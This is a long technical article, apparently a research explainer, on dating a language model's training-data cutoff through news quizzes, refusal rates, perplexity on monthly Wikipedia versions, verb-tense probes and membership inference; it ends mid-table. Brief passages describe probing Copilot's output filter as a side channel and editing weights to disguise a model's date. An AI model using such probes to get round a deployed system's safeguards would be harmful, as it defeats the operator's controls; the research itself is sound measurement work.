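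The scores after the drop average 0.19, which a model can reach by guessing. Pęzik and colleagues tested a Polish model, a version of Mistral Small 3.2 with further training, on 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It got full marks on 7.9% of them and one point on another 10.7%, an average of about 0.27 with no knowledge of the events. By that standard, none of gpt-oss-120b's scores after September 2023 are clearly better than guessing, so they don't show whether it has some knowledge of 2024. We can safely conclude that the model has substantial knowledge of the news up to the middle of 2023, but we can't tell from this test when its training data end.

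One leaderboard entry, "lkf_mk04_packed", has no listed developer, size, release date or reported cutoff, so a reader is roughly in the position of someone holding leaked weights. PELT finds one drop, in February 2023, but the yearly averages fall each year, from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.58, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.14, much like those of gpt-oss-120b. February 2023 is just where a single step best fits this decline, so it would be a mistake to report it as the end of the training data.

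Small models also tend to look older than larger ones from the same family. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for both versions of Gemma 3 in the benchmark, but the last drop comes in May 2024 for the larger one and in January 2024 for the smaller. The reported cutoffs also match within two other pairs, but the last drops come in September and March 2023 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and in August and January 2023 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Haiku. This is probably because a small model needs to see a fact more often to retain it, and the newest events have the least text about them. If an anonymous model's size is unknown, an early drop may partly reflect a small model.

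Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model from Alibaba, is the only model that PELT couldn't date. It averages 0.04 over the whole period and declines 87% of the questions. Its monthly average is a little above zero in most months up to January 2023 (0.26 at best), then exactly zero for the next 31 months. But the fall is less than a tenth of a point, too small to justify a changepoint at the penalty used. An investigator who read a date off this pattern by eye would be relying on a handful of answers. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests recall of past outcomes, has a rule against reporting a cutoff for a model whose recall doesn't beat chance.

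A flat line can also mean that the model's knowledge extends past the last question. The LLMLagBench questions end in October 2025, so a model with good knowledge of 2026 would score well throughout and show no drop. The scores make it obvious which case applies, but dating such a model requires newer questions.

### Refusals that look like ignorance

"I don't know" earns 0 points, the same as a wrong answer, so if post-training makes a model decline questions about anything after a declared date, its scores will fall at that date even if it could have answered correctly.

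To catch this, Pęzik and colleagues have the judge go through the answers again and mark refusals and evasive replies, and they report the refusal rate for each segment next to the score. For Grok-4, the rate rises from 6.5% before the first changepoint to 77% after the second. This rise could mean that the model was withholding answers it knew, which can be checked against the roughly 23% of later questions it did attempt. If it had known the answers and withheld most of them, those attempts should have scored about as well as before, giving an overall average of nearly 0.4 (0.23 × 1.67). Its actual average for 2025 is 0.04, so Grok-4 was mostly wrong when it did answer and does lack the knowledge.

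The original Mistral Small 3.2, before the Polish team's further training, is a similar case. It declined nearly every question about 2025 and answered just 15, all incorrectly. The Polish version answered many more and scored some points by luck. The average score after the cutoff therefore partly measures how readily a model guesses.

The check fails when a model attempts almost no questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declines 99% of questions about events after its last drop, in June 2024, and its monthly average is exactly zero for the following year. Google reports a cutoff of January 2025, seven months after the drop. When asked for its cutoff, the model gives July 2024, which is when the zeros begin. Post-training may have taught the model to treat July 2024 as its limit and decline questions about anything later, even though it has seen text from the following months. Or the model may know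 little about those months and be right to decline. With so few attempts, the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

To learn more about such a model, an investigator has to change the questions. The four-option test by Li and colleagues offers "I don't know" only in a separate run, so the model has to choose an answer in the main run, though this produces more lucky guesses. Another option is to leave out the date. The Adan Canto question does this, while the Brian Thompson question names 4 December 2024, which gives a model trained to decline later events an obvious cue. Questions about facts that change, such as the Vietnamese provinces, still need a date. If a model correctly answers undated questions about a given month but declines dated ones, it has knowledge of that month despite its refusals. Indirect questions, like those that exposed later knowledge in *Can Prompts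 Rewind Time for LLMs?*, may also help.

The chat template itself can cause refusals. Meta's template for its Llama models states a cutoff of December 2023 directly above a line with today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) put different dates in that second line and ran two Llama models on standard tests where the date should make no difference, including school mathematics problems. Some dates lowered the models' scores by at least 10 percentage points. In each of those cases, between 11% and 52% of the replies contained a refusal or a remark questioning the date. These dates fell both before and after the stated cutoff, and some were absurd, such as the year 3846. Four other model families with similar lines in their templates showed no significant loss. Anyone testing a model that might descend from Llama should therefore keep the template date fixed throughout the run, and should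 read some of the zero-scoring answers before treating them as evidence of ignorance.

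## What more can be learned when the weights are available?

An investigator who has a model's weights can measure its knowledge without asking it questions. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. A chat service normally returns only the tokens it picks. With the weights, the investigator can run the model on an existing document and read off the probability it assigns to each token that follows.

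This avoids the refusals that made Gemini 2.5 Flash so hard to date, because the model writes no reply. No operator can add text to the prompt, and the investigator needs no questions, reference answers or judge. Any dated document will do, and it supplies hundreds of measurements instead of one score. Post-training also changes the probabilities, so if a leak includes the base model, that is the better one to test.

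Most of the tests below don't require the full weights. They could be run through a web service that returned scores based on these probabilities for a user's own documents. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) calls access to such scores, but not to the weights, "gray-box".

### Perplexity

The usual way to summarize the probabilities is perplexity, which is low when a text is familiar to the model and high when it is unexpected. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) defines it as "the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood of a sequence". For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given all the tokens before it,

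perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Take the phrase "Prime Minister Keir Starmer" and treat each word as one token. Starmer took office in July 2024. The probabilities below are invented, for one model with training text up to 2025 and another with text up to 2023:

| Token | Text to 2025 | Text to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Minister | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keir | 0.30 | 0.003 |
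| Starmer | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Perplexity** | **2.5** | **7.8** |

For the newer model, the negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.11, 1.20 and 0.02. Their average is 0.91, so the perplexity is exp(0.91), or about 2.5. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens each time. For the older model, the figure for "Keir" is 5.81 instead of 1.20, which raises the average to 2.06 and the perplexity to 7.8.

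The whole difference comes from one token. Even the older model can complete "Keir" with "Starmer", because he had been in the news for years as leader of the opposition. In a real document most tokens carry no information about the date, so the perplexities of two neighbouring months differ only slightly, and an investigator needs many documents to see the difference. The investigator can also count only the informative tokens. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on newer web pages over time, includes a version of perplexity computed only on proper nouns.

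Unrelated models divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests models trained only on historical text, instead converts the total negative logarithm to bits and divides it by the length of the text in bytes. The four-word phrase is 27 bytes long, which gives 0.19 bits per byte for the newer model above and 0.44 for the older one.

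### Which month's Wikipedia fits best?

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to date training text. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and collected the version of each page current in every month from April 2016 to April 2023, or 85 versions per page. The topics stay the same, so differences between months come mainly from edits. If the training text contained the versions from March 2020, perplexity should be lowest for that month, because earlier versions contain wording that editors had since replaced and later versions contain sentences not yet written.

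The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every page in every monthly version.
2. For each month, discard the highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest. A page sometimes turns into a redirect for a month, with almost no text, and its perplexity then jumps for reasons that have nothing to do with the date.
3. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Averages of 12.0, 11.4 and 11.7 would become 1, 0 and 0.5.
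4. Take the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The rescaling lets investigators compare the shapes of curves from different models, but it hides how deep the dip is. Averages that run from 11.40 to 12.00 become a curve from 0 to 1, and so do averages that run from 11.40 to 11.41. Both models get a date, although the second date may be noise. An investigator should therefore also look at the unscaled averages.

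The method worked best on GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three open model families trained only on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Perplexity drops noticeably for all three around March 2020, the month the Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from. This was a favourable case because that copy has triple weight in the Pile.

Model size made little difference. Cheng and colleagues tested five sizes of Pythia, from under half a billion weights to 12 billion, and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion. The smaller models had more irregular curves, but the lowest point stayed at the same date within each family. This is an advantage over quizzes, which tend to make small models look older than large ones. The difference may arise because a small model that can't recall a fact when asked can still give the right wording a slightly higher probability.

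The method also works with far fewer than 5,000 pages. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on three models with 2,500, 1,000, 500, 250, 100 and 50 documents per month. The dates were consistent with the full results at 100 or more documents per month, but the curves began to be unreliable at 50. Someone with a specialized collection, such as a few hundred pages of frequently amended legal guidance, could therefore use the same procedure.

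For models trained mainly on web pages, perplexity was a much less accurate guide to the cutoff. RedPajama's training data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its perplexity is lowest on Wikipedia versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's web data run to February 2023, but its perplexity is lowest on versions from around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and traced these early dates largely to old copies of Wikipedia pages elsewhere on the web. The lowest perplexity therefore indicates the date of the versions most common in the training text, and the newest text can be years more recent.

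They also tried the method on three models whose developers had not released the training data. Llama 2 and Mistral had much earlier effective cutoffs than expected, while Google's Gemma matched Wikipedia as it was in roughly 2021. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that for such models they "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo", the institute's own open model, and anyone testing anonymous weights has the same difficulty.

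### Revised pages and articles published once

News articles usually don't change after publication, so they have no monthly versions to compare. Cheng and colleagues instead collected 500 different *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and measured perplexity on the first 256 tokens of each. The articles came from Common Crawl, a public web archive often used for training data. The series stops in 2020 because Common Crawl removed the newspaper's articles from its recent collections over copyright concerns. For every model they tested, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the last Common Crawl collection in the Pile was made.

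For a revised page, perplexity should rise on both sides of the best-matching version, so the lowest point identifies which version the model was trained on. This can be valuable when comparing it with a known model. For news, articles from 2017 and 2019 should have about the same perplexity if the training text covers both years, so the exact low point between them may be an accident. The useful date is where the curve turns upward, because that is where the model's coverage of the news ends. This is usually the better date for an investigator who wants to know how late the training data run.

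If a model can be shown to contain the text of a particular book, its training can't have ended before that text existed. Cheng and colleagues didn't use books for dating, and books neither change every month nor arrive in a steady stream.

News articles change from month to month, and some months are unusual, a problem that revised pages mostly avoid. In the spring of 2020, the start of the Covid pandemic filled newspapers with words and subjects that had been rare, which could explain part of the rise in the *New York Times* curves. Testing a model trained on news from 2021 or later would have helped check this, because such a model should show no rise in 2020 if the cause is missing training data. Cheng and colleagues did not test such a model on the news articles because their series ended too soon to date one.

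*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that check. Yan and colleagues trained twelve small models of 1.3 billion weights from scratch, each on web text collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They measured each model's perplexity on headlines about listed companies, grouped by quarter. For the 2020 model, perplexity turns upward around 2020 and keeps rising. They report the same pattern at every other model's cutoff and also publish the curve for 2017. The models were tested on the same headlines and differed only in the end date of their training data, so unusual news in one year can't explain all of the turning points.

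This is the best evidence that the method can find when a model's news data ends, but the conditions were easier than they would be with leaked weights. The researchers controlled the end date, and yearly cutoffs with quarterly headlines can't show whether the method finds the right month. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) also cites earlier work in which perplexity rises gradually the further a text lies beyond the training period. Articles from the first month after a cutoff may therefore have almost the same perplexity as those from the month before.

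### Dating a model by its verb tenses

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the Wikipedia method with the training data cutoffs of 13 base models. They used Cheng and colleagues' dates for eight models and repeated the procedure on five newer ones. The lowest point missed the cutoff by 2.71 years on average. For the five models trained on the Pile, the error was six months each. For the other eight, it averaged about four years, always in the direction of too early.

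They also tested a much simpler probe that uses grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model should give a high probability to "was" or "were". After a year still to come, it should prefer "is", "are" or "will". The investigator goes through the years in order and looks for the first one in which the present and future forms together have a higher probability than the past forms. Adding a month to the phrase gives a finer date. Here are five of the models:

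| Model | Training data cutoff | Wikipedia perplexity | Verb tense, with month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | May 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | January 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | April 2023 |

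The average error over all 13 models was 0.85 years for the version with years only and 0.75 years for the version with months. More than half of the monthly version's error comes from OLMo2-7B, which it gave an impossible date of 2029. Its estimates for the other 12 models were off by less than five months on average.

These figures make the probe look a little better than it is. All 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, so always answering "2023" would give an average error of only 1.15 years. Still, the years-only probe placed all the 2020 models in 2019 or 2020 and all the 2023 models between 2021 and 2024, so it separates the two groups. It needs testing on models from other years.

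The news quiz by Pęzik and colleagues independently supports the verb-tense date for Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version's quiz score drops in March 2023, one month before that date. Both dates are eight or nine months before Meta's reported cutoff and nearly four years after the lowest point on the Wikipedia curve. If the model had been anonymous, the agreement between the quiz and the verb tenses would have been a good reason to distrust the Wikipedia date.

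The tense probe is also hard to mislead with instructions in OLMo2-1B. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave a version of the model a system prompt stating the current year and tried 351 different years. The model repeated the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. Other models were less resistant, and the tenses of Qwen3.5-27B followed the prompt for 53.3% of the years. An investigator with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so resistance to further training matters more. When the researchers fine-tuned eight copies of OLMo2-1B on post-training data with all the years shifted by a fixed amount, the tenses reached the intended year in only one copy.

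Someone trying to disguise a model could edit its weights directly. In the same study, edits aimed at the link between years and tenses moved the tense date to within six years of the target in all eight attempts. But when asked for the current year, the edited models still answered 2022 or 2023. A large gap between the tense date and the stated year would be a reason to suspect tampering, although ordinary models can also have one.

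### Was this document in the training data?

If an investigator could check whether one particular document was in the training data, dating would be easier: test documents from successive months and find the latest one that was included. Researchers call this kind of test membership inference. A document in the training data is a "member" and any other document is a "non-member". (Related tests look for traces of the order in which a model received its training text, which is more useful for identifying a checkpoint.)

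The simplest version classifies a document as part of the training data if its perplexity is below some threshold. This produces many false positives, because simple, predictable text has low perplexity even if the model wasn't trained on it. Min-K% Prob is meant to correct for this by averaging over only the least probable *K*% of tokens. With *K* set to 25, it would keep one of the four tokens in the example above, which is "Keir" for the older model and "Prime" for the newer one.

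Min-K% Prob appeared to work on WikiMIA, a test set that uses old Wikipedia text as members and text from 2023 onward as non-members. It reached an AUC of about 0.7. AUC, the usual measure for these tests, is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. When Maini and colleagues tested the method on members and non-members from the same period, using Pythia and the Pile's own split of Wikipedia text, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

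As a control, they then replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text that the makers of the Pile had held back from training, and kept the non-members from 2023 onward. Neither group had been in Pythia's training data, so a true membership test should have found no difference between them. Min-K% Prob still achieved an AUC of 0.7. It was detecting when the text was written, and the older text looked like training data whether or not the model had been trained on it.

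Newer text names new people and events, and it repeats fewer phrases from the past than older text does. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) measured what share of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia text also appear in the training data. Among texts that were not in the training data, the average was 39.3% for those from the same period as the training data and 13.9% for later ones.

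Wording affects a model's accuracy even when the subject is timeless. *A Language Model from 1913* rewrote multiple-choice questions about everyday activities in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for a modern model, Qwen3-4B, and rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Removing questions with modern subjects, without rewriting the rest, had made almost no difference. Language changes much less in a year than in a century, but the experiment separates style from subject, which most comparisons of old and new text can't do.

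Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how well membership can be predicted from the text alone. They built classifiers that used only the words and dates in the documents, without access to a language model. On WikiMIA, one such classifier correctly identified 94.7% of the members while mislabelling 5% of the non-members. The best published membership test, which had access to a model, identified 43.2% at the same error rate. Just checking whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later gave 52.3%.

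Texts written a month apart can differ enough to help date them. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and "iccvfinalcopy" is a label in papers for a computer vision conference that had a submission deadline of 8 March. But most papers contain neither term, and their blind classifier for these two months correctly identified only 2.7% of members at a 1% error rate.

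This problem is serious for a publisher who wants to prove that a company trained on a particular book. The comparison text has to come from the same period as the book, or the result may only show that the book is older. An investigator dating a model wants to detect the period itself, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* accepts that telling training text from later text is a realistic task in its own right. But the investigator can still mistake a property of the documents for a property of the model. If articles from 2024 are full of rare names, their perplexity will be high for every model, including those trained on them.

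Running the same documents through a model with a known, later cutoff is a good way to check whether the later documents are inherently harder to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* did this with descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. For several models trained on historical text, bits per byte began to rise around their cutoffs and reached a higher level afterwards. For the modern Llama 3.1 8B, bits per byte stayed flat or fell slightly, so the later descriptions weren't inherently harder.

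Even a curve that passes this check can miss a small amount of newer text. TypewriterLM's perplexity rises after 1913, as expected, but the model also produced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced the leak to journals and other serials. Library records dated these by the first year of the series, so volumes printed decades later had passed the filter. A few such volumes barely affect an average over thousands of events. An investigator looking for the latest text in a model's training data therefore needs to ask the model about individual events as well as plot the average.

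Another check is to repeat the analysis with deliberately wrong cutoff dates. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) ran a membership test on books from the technical publisher O'Reilly, asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick the original passage from among paraphrases. With the real cutoff of October 2023 as the dividing line, the AUC was 0.635 (95% confidence interval 0.504 to 0.750). If changing style explained the result, false dividing lines should have worked about as well. In date order, the real cutoff was the first dividing line at which the interval excluded chance (0.5). This is some evidence against that explanation, but the interval's lower bound was barely above chance.

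Some false cutoffs later than the real one scored even higher. Two books that the researchers had classed as unseen turned out to have been partly available before the real cutoff, through a programme that sells unfinished books.

### Dating Copilot from what it wouldn't write

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, got around the time problem by using a filter that compares output with the training data. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching code it was trained on. This filter leaks information, because any code Copilot writes with it on should not be in the training data.

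It is harder to interpret the result when Copilot doesn't write the code, because the filter may have blocked it or the model may have generated something else. To distinguish the two, a tester can repeat the target in the prompt until any capable model would continue it, as "ABCD ABCD ABC" would be continued with D. If the system still doesn't produce the target, the filter is the likely cause. When users can switch the filter off, a tester can also compare the output with and without it.

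Debenedetti and colleagues applied the test to tqdm, a popular programming library for displaying progress bars. Its developers save their changes in dated batches called commits, so each piece of code has a reliable date. The researchers sampled commits whose code was still in the current version and plotted the share that the test classed as absent from the training data. The share rose noticeably in October 2021. Copilot's filter had let through some older code too, but it let through the code from every sampled commit after that date. The researchers concluded that GitHub probably last collected the data in October 2021, and noted that this matched the date for another OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-003.

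This method needs no weights, and a frequently updated project can give a finer date than a yearly or quarterly series of documents. But GitHub doesn't publish how the filter works. It seems to block approximate matches as well as exact ones, so it could stop new code that merely resembles old code. The filter is also part of the service, so GitHub could change the list it checks without retraining the model. If Copilot's weights leaked, the filter would not be in them, so an investigator would have to go back to measuring perplexity.

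## Why does the mix of training data blur the date?

The date estimated for RedPajama's Wikipedia text was nearly four years too early because of the other text in its training data. A developer who stops collecting text in a given month also has text from earlier months, in very unequal amounts, and most dating tests are sensitive to those amounts.

The size of the error depends on what the investigator is estimating. The best-matching version of a document, or the point where an average score drops, depends on how much text the model saw from each period. The latest event the model knows depends only on whether the training data included enough text about that event. If the training data contain ten extra copies of a 2019 page, the best match moves towards 2019, but the latest known event does not change.

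### Old pages in new web collections

Many public training sets start from Common Crawl, which publishes a new collection of web pages roughly every month. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) lists nine training sets that draw on it directly. A collection's date is when the crawler visited the pages, but the pages can be much older.

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in that month's collection came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) puts the June figure at 479 million out of 2.10 billion. So about two thirds of the August pages and three quarters of the June pages came from addresses the crawler had visited before. These shares are only a rough guide to the age of the text, because a newspaper's front page has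 new text on every visit and a new address can hold a copy of an old article.

Paris and colleagues fitted a simple model to the overlaps between collections from 2020 to 2025. They estimated that about 40% of websites belong to a permanent core that every crawl captures, while the rest appear in only some crawls. Individual pages are less durable. For an archive of German university websites, the same kind of model put the core at 6% of page addresses.

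*RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset built from that German archive, gives a more direct measure because it records every crawl in which each text appeared. Texts that no earlier crawl had captured made up 92.4% of the tokens from web pages and 49.4% of those from PDF files in the February 2013 crawl, but 40.5% and 8.3% in the June 2025 crawl. The shares fell partly because a later crawl can overlap with more earlier ones. Universities also probably keep old documents online longer than most sites do. Even so, well over half of the text in the 2025 crawl had already been online before.

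Statistics from Common Crawl seem to contradict this. They show that different monthly crawls share very little identical content, around the 1% error rate of the estimate. This is probably because the statistics compare whole pages, so a changed advertisement or timestamp makes an old article count as new. *RefinedGAW* compares the extracted text and checks each crawl against all earlier ones.

### What was in RedPajama's data

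To trace RedPajama's early date, Cheng and colleagues built search indexes over nearly 4 trillion tokens from several training sets. For each Wikipedia page in their test, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared each one with all the monthly versions of the page. If turning a document into the closest version took edits of less than 20% of its length, they counted it as a copy and assigned it to that version's month.

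RedPajama's data included the official 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023, some from as early as 2016. Most of the documents dated from around mid-2019, which is also where perplexity was lowest.

The early date therefore summarizes the mix fairly accurately. RedPajama used five Common Crawl collections from 2019 to 2023 and C4, a dataset made from a single April 2019 collection. LLaMA used C4 and five collections from 2017 to 2020, and its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was a few months earlier than RedPajama's. OLMo used C4 and twenty collections reaching into 2023, and it had the latest effective cutoff of the three.

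Newer models have the same problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues obtained Wikipedia dates for five OLMo2 and Llama models that were 37 to 63 months too early. They also counted how often each year appeared after the word "In" in OLMo2's pretraining data. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. People keep writing about past years, so this count makes the text look older than it is, but it shows how little of a training set concerns its final year.

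### Copies that deduplication misses

Deduplication should limit the influence of old pages by leaving one copy of each, but it can miss copies that differ slightly. In the data for FalconRW, Cheng and colleagues found two versions of Wikipedia's article on the Qing dynasty with the same wording but different footnote numbers. An editor had presumably added a reference higher up the page, which changed every number after it. The makers of C4 meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but the dataset has two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in their line breaks and spaces. RedPajama's Common Crawl data even contain ten exact copies of the article on Adam Sandler, although its makers had removed repeated paragraphs.

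These failures make a model look older. Other websites have had years to copy a 2019 version of an article, and crawlers have had years to capture it again, while the current version may appear only in the official Wikipedia copy. The bias is strongest for tests that compare versions of the same document, but it also affects quizzes about facts that change, such as Vietnam's provinces.

### One source repeated on purpose

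Developers sometimes repeat a source they consider valuable. The Pile, for example, gives its copy of Wikipedia triple weight. Repeating a source pulls the estimate towards that source's date, which may be earlier or later than the rest of the data.

Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary Pythia with a version trained on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication had removed the extra Wikipedia copies, so the older versions from Common Crawl had more influence. The sharp low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, which made the estimated date less accurate.

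The three Pythia models in van Adrichem and colleagues' comparison of dating methods were all trained on deduplicated data, but their table gives each a Wikipedia date of March 2020, which is the date Cheng and colleagues found for ordinary Pythia. The Wikipedia method's error on these models is therefore probably larger than the six months listed.

Repeated training data can also skew the estimated date. If a developer gave triple weight to a five-year-old encyclopedia, the model would have an equally sharp low point five years too early.

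### Thin coverage of the last months

The latest events have the least text when collection stops, and repeated crawling makes the imbalance worse, since an older article may appear in several collections. Suppose that every event leads to 100 pages in its first month, 30 in the second and 10 in each month after that. A developer uses six monthly collections, from January to June, each of which captures every page then online, and does not remove duplicates. These figures are invented:

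| Month of event | Different pages by the end of June | Copies in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| January | 170 | 850 |
| February | 160 | 680 |
| March | 150 | 520 |
| April | 140 | 370 |
| May | 130 | 230 |
| June | 100 | 100 |

The January event has 1.7 times as many pages as the June event but 8.5 times as many copies. If a model needed about 300 copies to answer questions about an event reliably, a quiz would place the end of its knowledge in April, two months before collection stopped. Perfect deduplication would reduce the difference between months, although June would still have the least text.

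Tests on new words show how little models retain from the end of their data. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean coinages, dated each by its first recorded use and asked models to define many of them. They reported results by year for five models, each of which could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. For comparison, GPT-5 defined 51.2% of all the words from before its cutoff and 21.2% of those from after it. A model can sometimes work out an unseen word from its parts, so a score of about 20% may reflect no knowledge at all. Part of each cutoff year also falls after the cutoff, which may lower the scores. Models would probably do better on events, because news spreads faster than slang.

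*Lüshi-1840* (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese text from before 1840 and measured how well it predicted year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after 1840, compared with a modern model. Its relative performance fell gradually from year to year, starting before 1840. Court chronicles dominate the training text for the Qing dynasty, and they stop with the reign that ended in 1820 because officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. Modern news appears much faster, but reference works, court judgments and statistical revisions also come out long after the events they describe.

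The decline in accuracy can take most of a year, even in a current model. On the financial questions of Li and colleagues, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 started to fall in October 2025 and reached its floor in June 2026, the month of the model's reported cutoff. The date of the floor also varied by subject, from March 2026 for overall market movements to June for industry news and August for economic policy. A test mainly about market movements would therefore give an earlier date than one about policy.

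Thin coverage probably also explains much of the gap between measured and reported cutoffs in *HindsightBench*, which tests models' recall of how markets moved in a given month. Among seven models with reported cutoffs, the measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier for five, the same for one, and a month later for one. For GPT-5.5, the measured cutoff was June 2025 and the reported cutoff was December 2025.

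### Newer text from later training stages

Text added in a later stage moves the estimate in the opposite direction. OLMo2 is a good test case because its developer, Ai2, has published the data and checkpoints for each stage. Ai2 pretrained it in two stages, a long one on general web text and then one on a smaller, higher-quality selection.

van Adrichem and colleagues applied their verb-tense probe to checkpoints from both stages. The date moved from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. It stayed fairly stable within each stage, so the jump came with the change of data. They also dated the two sets of training text directly, by counting which verb forms followed phrases such as "In 2019 there". That date moved too, from 2020 to 2024.

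The second stage did not correct the Wikipedia date, which was still in late 2018 for both finished base models. A modest amount of newer text can apparently shift one measure by two years while another still mostly reflects older copies. A large disagreement between methods is therefore a reason to suspect a mixed training history.

Post-training usually has less effect on dated knowledge. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 for the current year, the base models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016. After the first step of post-training, they answered 2023, the most common year in that step's data. The date implied by their verb tenses hardly changed. Post-training had taught the models which year to give without changing what they learned in pretraining.

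The mix blurs the date partly because most post-training examples contain no news. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) filtered several post-training datasets to remove facts that could become outdated, and most examples in every dataset passed. Much of the material concerned formatting instructions, mathematics and code. But one of the filter's own examples of a fact to keep is that React 18, a tool for building websites, introduced a particular feature. That fact won't become outdated, but React 18 came out in March 2022, so a model that learns it can no longer pass for one from 2021.

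*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, which suits dating better. It describes models meant to know nothing after a chosen date. Both the pretraining text and the post-training examples must exclude later knowledge, because a single source of later text would break that limit. For a cutoff of 2000, the paper's filter checks whether someone could have written an entire conversation using only knowledge available before then.

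### Text written by other models

Developers also train on text written by other models, which can move the estimate earlier or later. Suppose a developer stops crawling the web in June 2025. In March 2026, it uses a model whose knowledge runs to December 2025 to write practice conversations for a new model. If several of them mention the winner of an October 2025 election, the new model can learn the result even though the developer never collected a news report about it.

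The knowledge still gives a valid lower limit for the end of training, because the second model couldn't have described the result before the election. But an investigator who took October as the end of the developer's web crawl would be wrong by four months. The second model's knowledge of the autumn would probably be patchy, limited to whatever came up in the conversations.

If the second model is older, its output has the opposite effect. A model whose knowledge ends in October 2023 can write millions of pages in 2026 without mentioning anything after its cutoff, unless someone gives it newer material. Those pages add weight to facts from 2023 and earlier. They may also present outdated facts as current, in text that a developer would reasonably label as 2026.

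Developers also collect AI-written pages through ordinary web crawls. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) studies these pages in Common Crawl's archive, where an AI-written article at a new address looks like new material. How much they shift a model's effective cutoff is unknown. A researcher could measure this by training two small models on the same web text, with a newer model's output added to the training data for one of them, and giving both the same quiz about dated events.

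### Why do some models have two drops?

Two drops in a quiz score could be a sign of two training stages. Claude Sonnet 4 is the main example in LLMLagBench:

| Period of events | Average score (0 to 2) | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before 19 February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| 19 February 2023 to 16 December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After 16 December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

The last drop fits Anthropic's reported cutoff of January 2025. To explain the first drop, Pęzik and colleagues suggest that initial pretraining may have ended in early 2023, followed by selective updates or continued pretraining on limited data. This is plausible because later training stages can leave a measurable trace, as they did in OLMo2.

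GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this explanation better than Sonnet 4 does. Its first drop came in September 2021, the month of its reported cutoff, and its second in April 2022. Newer text from a later training stage would explain its partial knowledge between those dates.

Sonnet 4 attempted 71.3% of the questions in the first period and 53.2% in the second. A refusal scores zero, so its average score on the questions it attempted was 1.25 ÷ 0.713 = 1.75 in the first period and 0.93 ÷ 0.532 = 1.75 in the second. The first drop in its overall score therefore comes entirely from refusing more questions. Sonnet 4 may have refused more often because it had less information about the later events, or because post-training made it more likely to refuse questions about them. Only the first explanation would be evidence of thinner training data.

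There is a bigger problem with the training-stage explanation. Eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on one of two dates, a week apart:

| Model | Developer | First drop | Last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 19 February 2023 | December 2024 |
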